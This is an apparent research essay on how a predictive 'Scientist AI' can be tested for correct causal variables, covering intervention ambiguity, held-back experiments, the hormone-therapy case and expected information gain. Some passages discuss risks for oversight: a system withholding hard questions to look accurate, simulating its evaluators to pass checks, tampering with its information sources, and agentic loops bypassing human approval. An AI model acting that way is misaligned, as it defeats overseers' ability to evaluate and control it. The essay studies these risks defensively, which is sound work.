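A model in which poor sleep causes inflammation predicts all four results correctly, but the true model doesn't. Jørgensen and colleagues use these numbers for two unnamed variables and describe the actions as fine-tuned. Such a coincidence would be surprising in a real hospital. *Green and grue causal variables* discusses a related ambiguity, in which two sets of variables describe the same causal system equally well.

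The remaining rule accepts only the simplest action that sets the variable. Suppose researchers pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and the participants start exercising to protect their hearts. Most of us would say this is not a fair test of smoking, because smoking without the added exercise would be simpler. But simplicity is hard to measure. In one example, a person can go to any of three squares on the left, where the nearest square loses a point and each of the others wins one. A model predicts that going left wins two times in three. The model is right if the simplest way of going left is to choose a square at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, because the person then always goes to the nearest square and loses.

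Janzing and Garrido Mejia similarly propose first declaring certain actions elementary, then defining the causal structure so that each of these actions changes only one mechanism. They picture a box with several voltmeters and the same number of knobs. Someone who can see the wiring may know that a knob acts on only one voltage, but someone who sees only the meters has to judge the knob by its effects, as Sofia did. Tracing the wires from the knobs to the voltages is much the same task as tracing the wires between the voltages, so opening the box doesn't make the problem easy. It isn't an option at all for a variable like gross national product, which has no wires to trace.

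Artificial neural networks are an exception. A network's architecture is a causal graph, and researchers can set a unit's activation directly, so it seems clear what counts as an intervention.

### Correct variables and wrong predictions

The identifiability theorems don't close this gap. In an example by Jørgensen and colleagues, which I will give medical names, infection and inflammation each have variance 1, and each unit of infection raises inflammation by half a unit. A learner sees only linear mixtures of the two, in three settings:

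- the undisturbed system
- an outbreak that raises infection by one unit, and therefore inflammation by half a unit
- a trial that sets inflammation at random, with a mean of 1

These data meet the conditions of the theorem by Squires and colleagues, so the learner recovers both variables, the arrow between them and the strength of the effect, up to the numbering and scale of the variables.

Now suppose a contaminated drug raises infection by one unit, and an irritant in it adds half a unit to inflammation. The drug changes infection exactly as the outbreak did, so the rule that accepts only perfect interventions and the single-variable rule both count it as the same intervention. The model predicts that inflammation will rise by half a unit, but it rises by a whole unit.

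The theorem assumes that each change in the learner's data affected only one variable, which was true here. It assumes nothing about people's later actions, so correct predictions about new actions require a further assumption about all the actions people might take. If each of those actions changes only one variable, the recovered model and any renumbered or rescaled version of it will predict correctly under the single-variable rule.

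The learner in this example had the right variables, and its answer about raising infection alone was correct. The mistake was to treat the drug as if it only raised infection. A failed prediction doesn't by itself show whether the model or the interpretation of the action is wrong.

### Learners that act and learners that read

A learner that acts has the same problem. A robot that gives people stimulants to keep them awake knows what it gave them without relying on anyone's report, but it doesn't know whether the stimulant affects inflammation directly. In the dialogue, Omar acts, and he is no better than Sofia at telling what he has changed. Baumgartner and Drouet give the example of using an antidepressant to test whether depression causes insomnia. The test is informative only if an earlier study has established that the drug has no direct effect on sleep. A learner with its own laboratory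 could run that study, but a passive learner could get the result by reading it.

Descriptions of procedures matter even more to a passive learner when the variable is an aggregate. In another example from Spirtes and Scheines, patients with a medium level of total cholesterol have a 10% chance of heart disease if their HDL is high and their LDL low, and an 80% chance if their HDL is low and their LDL high. A randomised trial of one diet might find either figure without revealing that the result depended on the diet. If researchers report only that they set total cholesterol to medium, the predictor may apply the figure to the wrong diets. The report needs to include the name of the diet, and preferably separate measurements of LDL and HDL.

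A Bayesian predictor has an advantage over Sofia because it must lower a model's probability when the model needs an unlikely assumption to fit the data. Suppose researchers set B to 5 in thousands of volunteers, and A keeps its usual distribution. This is strong evidence against the model in which B causes A, unless the procedure also reset A. Doubt about such a side effect limits the evidence just as doubt about whether anyone set B does. If the side effect has a probability of 1%, the evidence against the model can't exceed 100 to 1. A second trial that disturbs sleep in an unrelated way, say with noise instead of a stimulant, raises the limit to 10,000 to 1 if the side effects of the two procedures are independent. Reports of several different procedures can therefore be worth more than one very large trial.

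Users could also avoid the problem by asking only about actions. A doctor could ask what happens to a fever when the patient takes a particular dose of ibuprofen, rather than what happens when inflammation falls. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider this option for their box, where only the knobs would count as things anyone can intervene on. They object that this gives up on understanding what happens inside the box. The predictor would also lose much of the benefit of having a variable for inflammation, which is to help forecast the effects of drugs that nobody has tried.

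Matching actions to interventions may become harder when an AI system designs the experiments. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a language model may now propose an experiment, have a human scientist carry it out, and then judge from the scientist's report whether the result refutes a causal model. Human scientists may share unspoken ideas about what it means to intervene on B only, but there is less reason to expect a language model to share them. In new fields, even people may have no such ideas. For example, developers can use several training methods to try to make a language model more honest, but they have no shared intuition that settles whether these are all the same intervention.

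If the network that proposes experiments for the Scientist AI produced only the instruction "set B to 5", the people carrying it out would be in Omar's position. The instruction should name the stimulant and the dose, and include a check for side effects that doesn't depend on the prediction being tested. For example, measuring inflammation after the dose but before bedtime could reveal a direct effect of the stimulant, because no one would have lost sleep yet.

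## Testing whether the variables are fixed

Once people have described an experiment precisely, they can ask the predictor for a result it has not seen. They can also use past experiments if the results were kept out of the training data. By the standard proposed earlier, a variable is tied to inflammation if the predictor's answers match what would happen if something changed the inflammation. Developers can test this by comparing the answers with the results of experiments that changed it.

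### A test with held-back experiments

The test has five steps:

1. Choose experiments with well-described procedures, and decide in advance how to score the answers.
2. Remove the results from the training data, both by date and by topic.
3. Ask the predictor for the result of each experiment, and then ask the matching question about what people observed without an experiment.
4. Score both answers.
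5. Repeat with predictors that the developers trained separately, and check whether they agree.

Removing everything after a certain date from the training data takes little extra work, because every training run already has a cut-off. But a new trial often resembles older ones, so a predictor may do well by averaging past results. Removing a whole topic, such as every experiment on drugs that reduce inflammation, makes averaging harder, but it requires a new training run and a search for every review, textbook and news story that mentions the results.

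For a fever drug, the experimental question might be how much lower fever will be in patients who get the drug by lottery than in those who don't. The matching observational question is how much lower fever is in the hospital's records among patients whose doctors prescribed the drug than among those whose doctors didn't. A predictor that confuses correlation with causation will give the same answer to both. Testers can therefore check whether its experimental answer is closer to the experiment's result than its observational answer is, as it should be whenever the true answers differ. If the true answers are nearly the same, good scores on both are little evidence that the predictor can tell causation from correlation.

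A proper scoring rule penalises a confident mistake more than an uncertain answer. Testers should also count the questions the system declines to answer, because the deployment layer in Bengio and colleagues' design can withhold predictions, and a system that withheld the hard ones would look more accurate than it is.

One test is to compare predictors trained separately, with different random initial settings or different encodings of their priors. If they agree about observations but disagree about interventions, their training has probably settled something that the data don't. If they also agree about interventions, that is weaker evidence that the data fix the variables, since all the predictors may share the same mistaken assumption.

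The pattern of mistakes can help locate the fault. In the three-line model of infection, inflammation and fever, with all coefficients equal to 1, a drug that removes one unit of inflammation lowers fever by 1 unit. Testers could ask the predictor how much the drug lowers fever.

| Answer | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | The predictor used the difference between observed patients, which includes the effect of infection |
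| 0 | The arrow is reversed, so that fever causes inflammation |
| 2 | The names "infection" and "inflammation" are swapped |
| Right for one drug and wrong for another | The variable blends several quantities, or one drug has a side effect |
| Anywhere from 0 to 2, with wide uncertainty | The predictor lacks data |

One answer is seldom enough to diagnose the error, because a predictor might also output 2 if it overestimated the effect. Testers could then ask about infection, where the right answer is 2 but a predictor with swapped names would output 1. They could also describe the drug by its chemistry and dose, without using the word "inflammation". If the answer is then right, the name probably caused the error.

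When the predictor is uncertain, testers can add more records of the same kind. If the uncertainty shrinks, the predictor had too few records. If it doesn't, several models probably fit the records equally well, and the predictor needs a different kind of data.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

*Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* describes hormone therapy as one of the best-known cases in which observational studies and randomised trials disagreed. Many women took estrogen after menopause, often with a second hormone, progestin. Observational studies suggested that hormone users had a 40 to 50% lower risk of coronary heart disease.

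One of the largest was the Nurses' Health Study. In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000) reported on 70,533 nurses over up to 20 years. After adjusting for age, smoking, weight and other risk factors, they found that the risk of a major coronary event was 0.64 times as high in nurses taking estrogen plus progestin as in those who had never taken hormones (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.85). They argued that healthier habits probably didn't explain the difference, because it was almost the same when they compared only nurses who saw a doctor regularly.

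The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79 to either the two hormones or a placebo. Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues (2002), in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*, reported coronary events in 164 of the 8,506 women assigned to hormones and 122 of the 8,102 assigned to placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups, was 1.29, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. Adjusting for the researchers' repeated looks at the data widens the interval to 0.85 to 1.97.

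Suppose a predictor had only the observational studies and used the nurses' figure to forecast the trial's result. If errors in the logarithm of the ratio are normally distributed, and we allow for chance in both studies, the probability of a result of 1.29 or higher would be about 1 in 14,000.

A better predictor would also account for how often such forecasts had failed. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* cites a review in which 62% of observational and randomised studies on the same topic had odds ratios that differed by more than 50%. If the logarithms of such differences are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is about 0.82. A predictor using a similar figure from earlier studies would still have had a central forecast of 0.64, but with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 3.2. It would have given a 29% chance that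 the hormones would raise the rate of heart disease, and a 20% chance of a result of at least 1.29.

This calculation is crude, since some of those disagreements must come from small studies. But wide uncertainty was justified, because the nurses had chosen whether to take hormones, and the researchers might not have measured every relevant difference between those who did and those who didn't. A smaller trial had also found no overall benefit in 2,763 women who already had heart disease. Sadovsky, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports that Grady and Hulley had concluded before the 2002 result that doctors needed more randomised evidence to recommend hormones for preventing heart disease.

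The width of the earlier forecast also affects what the predictor learns from the trial.

| Question | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| How did nurses taking both hormones compare with those who never took any? | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| What do the two hormones do to the rate in women like those in the trial? | 0.64, with an interval of 0.13 to 3.2 | 1.27, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.6 |

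The answer about the nurses stays the same because the trial didn't change their records. The answer about the hormones' effect moves almost all the way to the trial's result. The predictor now assigns a 98% probability to the hormones raising the rate, or 84% if it uses the more cautious interval. If it had treated the nurses' narrow interval as its uncertainty about the effect, its estimate would have moved to 0.96, implying that the hormones do almost nothing.

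Distrusting all observational studies would also be a mistake. For stroke, the nurses' study found a relative risk of 1.45 with the two hormones, close to the trial's 1.41.

Removing the trial's main paper, from July 2002, would not have been enough to stop its results from leaking. The nurses' paper of December 2000 mentions a press release suggesting that heart risk might rise in the first year of treatment, and in the spring of 2000 and again in 2001 the organisers told the women in the trial about increased heart attacks, strokes and blood clots.

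Researchers later traced much of the disagreement to a difference in what the studies measured. As *Point* explains, the observational studies began with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed the early period of higher risk, while the trial measured what happens when women start. *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, by Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, copied the trial's design using the nurses' data. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (2005) compared the trial with another group of women and found rather similar effects after controlling for confounding and the time since each woman had started, although some difference remained for stroke. However, the trial's yearly figures are noisy. The ratio was 1.78 in the first year and close to 1 in the third and fourth, but 2.38 in the fifth, and Rossouw and colleagues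 found no significant trend over time.

"Hormone therapy" also names more than one intervention. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* gives a hazard ratio of 0.95 (interval 0.79 to 1.16) for estrogen alone, which was tested in a separate trial. A review, *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, reports that women who start soon after menopause may face different risks from those who start much later. A predictor with a single variable for "takes hormones" could fail in the same way as one with a single variable for total cholesterol.

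Even separate variables for LDL and HDL cholesterol would not have corrected the forecast. Compared with placebo, the two hormones lowered LDL by 12.7% and raised HDL by 7.3%, and both changes should protect the heart. But the hormones also doubled the rate of clots in the veins. A predictor that considered only cholesterol would have predicted the wrong result, even with a correct arrow from hormones to cholesterol.

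### What a good score lets a tester infer

Richens and Everitt (2024) connect this kind of test to causal models in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that any agent that adapts well enough to a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They count prediction as a decision task, so their theorem can apply to a system that only answers questions.

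The changes are local interventions, which alter one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, and random mixtures of these. The system is told which change has occurred but cannot retrain afterwards. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible average. If its regret is zero for every such change, a tester can use its decisions alone to work out the exact causal graph and probabilities for everything that influences the score. If the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are small too, though weak arrows may be missing from the graph. The theorem has rare, finely tuned exceptions and assumes that the system's decisions don't affect the environment.

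The proof relies on finding the point at which the best decision changes. Suppose 80% of patients would have a fever if somebody gave them inflammation. A tester asks the system to guess whether a patient has a fever, and says that, with probability q, somebody gave the patient inflammation, and otherwise somebody made sure there was no fever. The chance of a fever is 0.8q, so the best guess changes from "no" to "yes" when q passes 0.625. A tester who sees the guess change there can calculate that the system is using a probability of 0.5/0.625, or 80%. If 90% of patients observed to have inflammation have a fever, a system that used this figure instead would change its guess at about 0.556. If a predictor reports probabilities, the tester can ask for the probability directly.

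The theorem requires good performance under local interventions on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and no real test can cover them all. Two hundred held-back trials can support only the parts of the model that those trials depend on. A test scored only on fever also provides no evidence about variables that don't influence fever.

Good performance on unshifted data (data from the same process as the training data) doesn't support any such inference. In the example of inflammation and poor sleep, a predictor could get the best possible score with either causal model or with none. Richens and Everitt point out that a predictor can't adapt to interventions if the training data and any justified assumptions don't determine the causal model. A more demanding test can reveal this problem without fixing it.

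Even perfect answers about one kind of intervention may not determine the answers about another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments, P and Q. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two causal models fit everything the AI has learned, but P is better for these patients under one model and Q is better under the other.

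| Patients | Good outcomes with P | Good outcomes with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, one model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, the other model | 80% | 40% |

The original data show that, with blood pressure fixed, Q's success rate is somewhere between 40 percentage points below P's and 80 points above it. But a tester who held back only ordinary trials of P and Q would never discover which model the AI used. The held-back experiments should therefore include unfamiliar combinations of interventions as well as new trials of familiar ones.

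### Results from existing systems

Methods designed to find hidden causal variables have done badly on a simple physical test. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a light tunnel, which is a box with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters, light sensors and a camera. They controlled five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. Because they knew the true values of these inputs, they could check whether each method recovered them from the images and sensor readings.

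One method, contrastive causal representation learning, received the kind of data its identifiability theorem requires. The 60,000 images included 10,000 from the undisturbed system and 10,000 from interventions on each input. Its recovered variables had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the true inputs, and its causal graphs had 7.6 arrow errors on average. Five runs from different random starting points produced very different graphs, so comparing runs would have revealed a problem even if nobody had known the true inputs.

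Gamella and colleagues then replaced the real images with similar ones from a noise-free simulator. The correlation rose to 0.89, and the number of arrow errors fell to two, the same in all five runs. They concluded that the method is very sensitive to noise in the process that turns inputs into images. Since every run still had errors, consistent results across runs don't guarantee a correct graph.

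Another method, CITRIS, learned from sequences over time, with labels showing which input each intervention had changed. Its variables explained only about 9% of the variation in the matching inputs on the real data and 12% on the simulated data. A third method compared different views of the same scene. It recovered the colours of the lamp but not the angles of the filters, even though a sensor reading gave each angle almost exactly. The images also contained enough information to recover the angles, since an ordinary network trained on the correct angles could do so.

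The researchers chose the causal relations between the inputs, so the experiment mainly tests assumptions about how hidden variables produce observations. They note that a method that passed might still fail elsewhere. The failures are more informative than a pass would be, because most real systems are harder than a lamp and two filters. But these failures are only indirect evidence about a Scientist AI, which would start with named variables and a great deal of written science.

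In studies by Vivalt and by Bansal and colleagues, language models did better at predicting experiments. Vivalt's test already holds back results by date. It could be made a test of causal variables by adding matching observational questions and looking at cases where the experimental and observational answers should differ.

Some evidence also suggests that a model can learn the hidden state behind its data. Richens and Everitt describe work from 2022 in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. The model learned passively, but from records of moves that players had made. Othello also has a few exact rules, which makes it a much easier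 case than medicine.

### Checking what the sentences mean

Developers can test the assumptions behind semantic anchoring by comparing the predictor's answers to related sentences.

One test checks whether the predictor gives paraphrases nearly the same probability, such as "Compound C lowers blood pressure" and "Blood pressure falls because of compound C". Another checks whether the probabilities of a statement and its denial, such as "C lowers blood pressure" and "C does not lower blood pressure", add up to 100%. Testers need to enter the denial as a separate sentence, because if the software treats it as the first sentence with the value "false", the total will be 100% whatever the predictor has learned.

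Another check is whether the predictor distinguishes facts from reports. Its probability that C lowers blood pressure should be able to differ from its probability that experts say so. The first probability should also change more in response to a good measurement than to another expert repeating what the others said.

A consistent misreading can pass many of these checks.

| Check | "x" means "experts believe x" | "x" means the fact where people have measured it, and expert belief elsewhere | "Infection" and "inflammation" are swapped |
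|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Contradiction | Often passes | Often passes | Passes |
| Fact against report, for facts already measured | Fails when experts were wrong | Passes | Fails if tests distinguish the two |
| Results of held-back experiments | Fails when experts are wrong | Fails when experts are wrong | Fails if a drug changes only inflammation |

The contradiction check can catch the belief readings when experts are undecided. Suppose there is a 30% chance that experts believe C works, a 20% chance that they believe it doesn't, and a 50% chance that they are undecided. A predictor that reads "C works" and "C doesn't work" as claims about what experts believe will give them 30% and 20%, which add up to only 50%. But if it reads the denial as "experts do not believe that C works", it will give the denial 70%, and it will pass the check because the total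 is 100%.

An interpretation in which a variable sometimes refers to the facts and sometimes to what experts believe is the hardest to detect, because it agrees with every measurement the predictor has seen. Friedl and colleagues describe the danger of a system that simulates its evaluators. Such a system could pass the same checks if the evaluators shared the experts' mistakes. Testers therefore need measurements that the predictor hasn't seen, on questions where experts may be wrong.

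Hormone therapy would have been a good question of this kind in 1997, but one question would not have been enough. A predictor that interpreted the sentence correctly might still have expected the hormones to protect the heart, because most of the evidence suggested they would. Suppose instead that testers hold back the results for 100 treatments that experts endorse, and 70 turn out to work. A predictor that reports expert belief might give each treatment a 95% chance of working, for an average squared error of about 0.27. A predictor that had learned how often experts are right about such treatments would give each a 70% chance, for an average squared error of 0.21.

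## Choosing the experiments people must run

When a predictor is unsure because several causal models fit its records equally well, people have to find data that would distinguish them. They can use the predictor's probabilities to decide where to look.

### What one measurement is worth

In the example of inflammation (A) and poor sleep (B), data from undisturbed patients provide no evidence about which causes the other. Suppose a researcher sets one volunteer's B to 5 and measures A. If A causes B, the result comes from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but if B causes A, it comes from N(2.5, 0.5).

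We can measure the evidence in a result *a* by the natural logarithm of the ratio between its two probability densities. The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The evidence that A causes B is

ln [p₁(a) / p₂(a)] = (a − 2.5)² − a²/2 − ½ ln 2.

The last term is about 0.35. A result of exactly 0 gives 6.25 − 0.35 = 5.9 nats, which is the factor of 366 from the earlier discussion of a researcher's note. Other results give more or less, so the experiment's value depends on the average over possible results.

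If A causes B, a² is 1 on average and (a − 2.5)² is 1 + 6.25 = 7.25, so the average evidence for the first model is 7.25 − 0.5 − 0.35 = 6.4 nats. If B causes A, a² is 0.5 + 6.25 = 6.75 on average and (a − 2.5)² is 0.5. With the signs reversed, the average evidence for the second model is 3.375 − 0.5 + 0.35 = 3.2 nats. These averages, called Kullback–Leibler divergences, correspond to odds of about 600 to 1 and 25 to 1. They differ because the second model makes a narrower prediction, so a result near 0 counts against it more heavily than a result near 2.5 counts against the first.

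The same calculation works for other experiments.

| What the researcher does | Nats if A causes B | Nats if B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| Only observes A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Sets B to 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sets B to 2 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| Sets B to 5 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Sets A to 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Setting B to 5 provides the most evidence, but only about 1 patient in 5,000 sleeps that badly, and few people would volunteer for it. Six volunteers with B set to 2 would provide slightly more evidence on average, whichever model is true. About 8% of patients sleep worse than that, so an ethics committee might well prefer the larger experiment.

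### Expected information gain

People choosing an experiment don't yet know which model is true, so they need a score that averages over the possibilities. Expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment's result would reduce uncertainty about the models. For an experiment that sets B to 5 and measures A, it is the mutual information I(W; A) under do(B = 5), where W is the causal model.

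With two equally probable models, no experiment can gain more than one bit. Setting one volunteer's B to 5 would gain about 0.74 bits. (The figures in nats can be much larger because evidence has no such ceiling. Going from 99% to 99.99% certainty takes a lot of evidence but removes little uncertainty.)

A Scientist AI could estimate the gain from its answers to true-or-false questions. Suppose it is asked whether A exceeds 2 after do(B = 5), and it answers with a probability of 2% if A causes B, 76% if B causes A and 39% overall. A 39% chance carries 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Once the model is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.16 bits if A causes B and 0.79 bits if B causes A, or 0.48 bits on average. The expected gain from learning whether A exceeds 2 is therefore 0.49 bits of information about which model is correct.

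If every model gave the same 39%, as for a well-understood disease, the outcome would be just as uncertain, but we would learn nothing about the models from it. A good experiment is one for which the models predict different results, so the automated system in *ATLAS* (2026) picks experiments that maximise the disagreement among its candidate models. The idea predates current AI. *Entropy-Based Search Algorithm for Experimental Design* (2010) used what remained unknown about a set of models to select the next measurement.

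The score can mislead when the correct model is missing from the list. If a hidden common cause explains both A and B, A stays at N(0, 1) after do(B = 5), just as it would if A caused B. A system that compared only the original two models would wrongly conclude from a result near 0 that A causes B. Setting A to 2 would reveal the mistake, because the mean of B would rise to 2 if A causes B and stay at 0 otherwise. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) argues that automated scientists need a signal to stop and refer the problem to people when every model in their library is wrong.

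A trained network can also miss good models. Bengio and colleagues admitted in 2025 that nothing guarantees it will find them all. They suggested giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least would not miss those.

An experiment might also provide a lot of information that users don't need, such as how ward noise varies overnight when they want to treat inflammation. Users could avoid this by asking for the expected information gain about one statement they care about, such as whether sleeping pills reduce inflammation.

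### Who scores and who chooses

In the 2025 plan, the experiment generator is a network that proposes experiments, relying on a second network to estimate their information gain. To train this estimator, the system samples a candidate experiment, then a theory from the posterior, then an outcome that the theory predicts. It then calculates how much more probable the outcome is under that theory than on average over all the theories.

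For do(B = 5), the computer might sample the theory that A causes B, and then the outcome 0. That outcome is almost twice as probable under this theory as on average across the two theories, so it scores nearly one bit. An outcome of 1.5 from the same theory would score −0.4 bits, because it is misleading evidence for the other theory. Averaging the scores of many such simulated draws, with no real volunteer, gives the expected gain of 0.74 bits.

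The generator then learns to propose experiments more often when their estimated gain is higher. Another copy of the Scientist AI screens the proposals for danger before people choose among them, and the results are not used until the next training run.

*AIMBio-Mat* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for materials research. Its software ranks the experiments that pass its access and safety rules, and an expert can accept the recommendation, override it or ask for more evidence. The platform logs all three responses. In *auto-psych* (2026), by contrast, an AI agent selects the stimuli with the highest expected information gain, puts the study online and recruits the participants without needing anyone's approval.

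### Whether seeking information is a goal

A system that looks for the most informative experiment seems to have a goal after all. In 2025 its designers warned that an AI designing real experiments might tamper with the sources of its information. They proposed excluding such tampering from the experiments it can consider, and modeling the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which the experiment takes place.

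In 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave a more general answer to the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments and gather information. They reply that the component that acts can be separate from the one that must stay honest. The ban on rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers still applies, but people can choose the experiments, or developers can write separate code, called a scaffold, that chooses them by explicit and audited criteria. If a learned component selects which databases or tools to use, it should be judged by how closely the predictor matches the posterior, and never by its effects on the world.

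I think this works for the score itself. The figure of 0.74 bits follows from the posterior, as the 39% does, and a predictor that adjusted either number to influence people would match its training target less well. The argument works less well for a larger system built around the predictor. If a program sent the top-ranked experiment to a robotic laboratory, added the result to the data and repeated the cycle, the combined system would be seeking information even if the predictor was disinterested. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the predictor may be agentic, and their safety theorem doesn't cover such a system.

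Human approval may not add much protection either. Someone who receives 200 proposals a day and approves 199 of them is hardly choosing.

Ranking experiments by estimated gain also favours those the estimator overrates. Suppose 10,000 candidate experiments would each gain 0.1 bits, and the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The top-ranked candidate will typically appear to gain almost 0.5 bits because the estimator overrated it most. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a generator that optimises for high scores will find such errors more often than a person browsing the list. Developers could check the estimator on archived experiments before relying on it.

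A subtler problem is that, between training runs, a company will be tempted to keep whichever experiment generator led to the most discoveries. This is still the kind of selection by consequences that the design forbids for predictors. The company could follow the rule more closely by judging generators only on fixed, archived data, but it would then ignore the evidence that customers care about most.

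### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Even without experiments, a predictor affects the world once people read its answers. Suppose a patient's fever has a 60% chance of returning if nobody publishes a forecast. Nurses who see a high forecast watch the patient more closely, so a published forecast q lowers the chance to 0.6 − 0.5q. Publishing 60% would make the true chance 30%, and only a forecast of 40% would still be right after publication.

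Bengio and colleagues therefore require the predictor to answer questions of the form "What is the probability of y if somebody sets the published answer to q?" They write this with do( ) to distinguish setting an answer from observing one. In the ward's records, patients with high forecasts were usually sicker to begin with. Setting a patient's forecast to 90% by hand would change how the nurses behave afterwards, but not how sick the patient already was. So the design lets such an intervention change the predictor's probabilities only for future events.

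The safety check also depends on these questions. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it.

Sometimes more than one forecast would prove right. If people hoard a drug whenever the published chance of a shortage is above 50%, the true chance might be 90% after a high forecast and 10% after a low one. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are then both self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose between them, and it could pick the one with the lower predicted harm. In other cases no forecast would prove right, for example if the government releases its reserves whenever the forecast is high. The scaffold can then pick one that comes close.

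The 2025 plan relied more on asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. This gives the correct 60% for the fever and prevents the answer from affecting events. But nurses who do read the answer need the 40% figure.

A predictor can't learn the effects of its forecasts from records made before it existed. Records of its ordinary use won't help much either. The predictor gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question, so these records seldom show what a different answer would have done. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which a prediction can affect its own outcome, and adding the results to the dataset.

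Developers might, for instance, have groups of players choose between red and blue after seeing a forecast of red's chance of winning, set randomly to 20% or 80%. If red wins 35% of the games with the low forecast and 65% of those with the high one, the forecast clearly influences the players. If red's win rate rises linearly between those two points, only a forecast of 50% would be accurate.

These data are interventional, and the treatment is the predictor's own kind of output. The predictor still hasn't acted to obtain them, because the developers designed the game and the lottery determined the numbers. The results may not carry over to nurses, since people may follow a forecast about colours for fun but distrust one about a patient they know. Developers would therefore probably need staged cases in several settings, including some with professional users and realistic but harmless decisions.

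### What it costs to leave the experiments to people

Systems that choose and run their own experiments already exist. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised its probabilities. King maintains that a predictive model does not count as an AI scientist, however valuable its predictions. Adam's successor, Eve, now uses language models and automated reasoning in a laboratory. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that this laboratory needs minimal human intervention.

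Such laboratories can be much faster than people. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes Genesis, a system intended to run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. At five minutes per cycle, a person would need about 83 hours to approve one day's cycles.

In much of medicine, however, the experiment takes most of the time. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A week of human review adds about 4% to the length of a six-month trial. The AI-driven research Zitnik describes also includes human review, since scientists choose the experiments while the AI records which hypothesis led to each result.

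Retraining could cause a longer delay. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest effective dose out of 1,024, and they know that every higher dose also works. A system that learns from each result before choosing the next test can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests. A predictor that learns only through monthly retraining would need ten months to do this. Researchers could instead test 31 evenly spaced doses in the first month and the 31 doses within the right interval in the second. This would save eight months but require 62 tests instead of 10.

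The Scientist AI may not have to wait for retraining, though. Its design lets new documents enter the context of a question after the sorting step. A user could therefore add "A was 0 after somebody set B to 5" to the next question and get an updated answer without any change to the network. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) measures a system by how much it improves through experience during operation, rather than staying frozen at deployment. By that measure, the predictor's answers can improve even though its network is frozen. Adding results this way recovers much of the speed of a closed loop. It also makes it easy for a company to build a closed loop by having the scaffold choose the experiments, so the protection would depend more on the audit than on any delay.

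A more lasting problem is that the predictor learns only from experiments people are able and willing to run. A drug company has little reason to pay for a trial of cheap earplugs, even if that trial would yield more information than any trial of a new pill. A published ranking can at least show funders which questions they are leaving unanswered. Until someone runs the trial, the predictor has no basis for changing its answer of 39%.

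A robotic laboratory has no advantage over a passive predictor when nobody can run the decisive experiment, as with the effects of twenty years of poor sleep. Other experiments may be too dangerous to try. Bengio and colleagues hope that a Scientist AI could help people find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, but testing this by building one could be catastrophic. They ask whether there is a series of smaller experiments that offers strong assurance at every step, but they don't claim to know that there is.

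Expected information gain can still help with such questions, because it applies to existing records as well as new experiments. Suppose building works near one ward raised every patient's poor-sleep score by 2 and affected inflammation only through sleep. Average inflammation on that ward should then have risen by 1 under the model in which B causes A, and stayed the same under the other model. Each patient's pair of scores would provide 1 nat of evidence on average, so seven patients would provide more evidence than the volunteer whose B was set to 5. The predictor could recommend those records before anyone had thought to collect them, and a researcher would only have to request them from the hospital.
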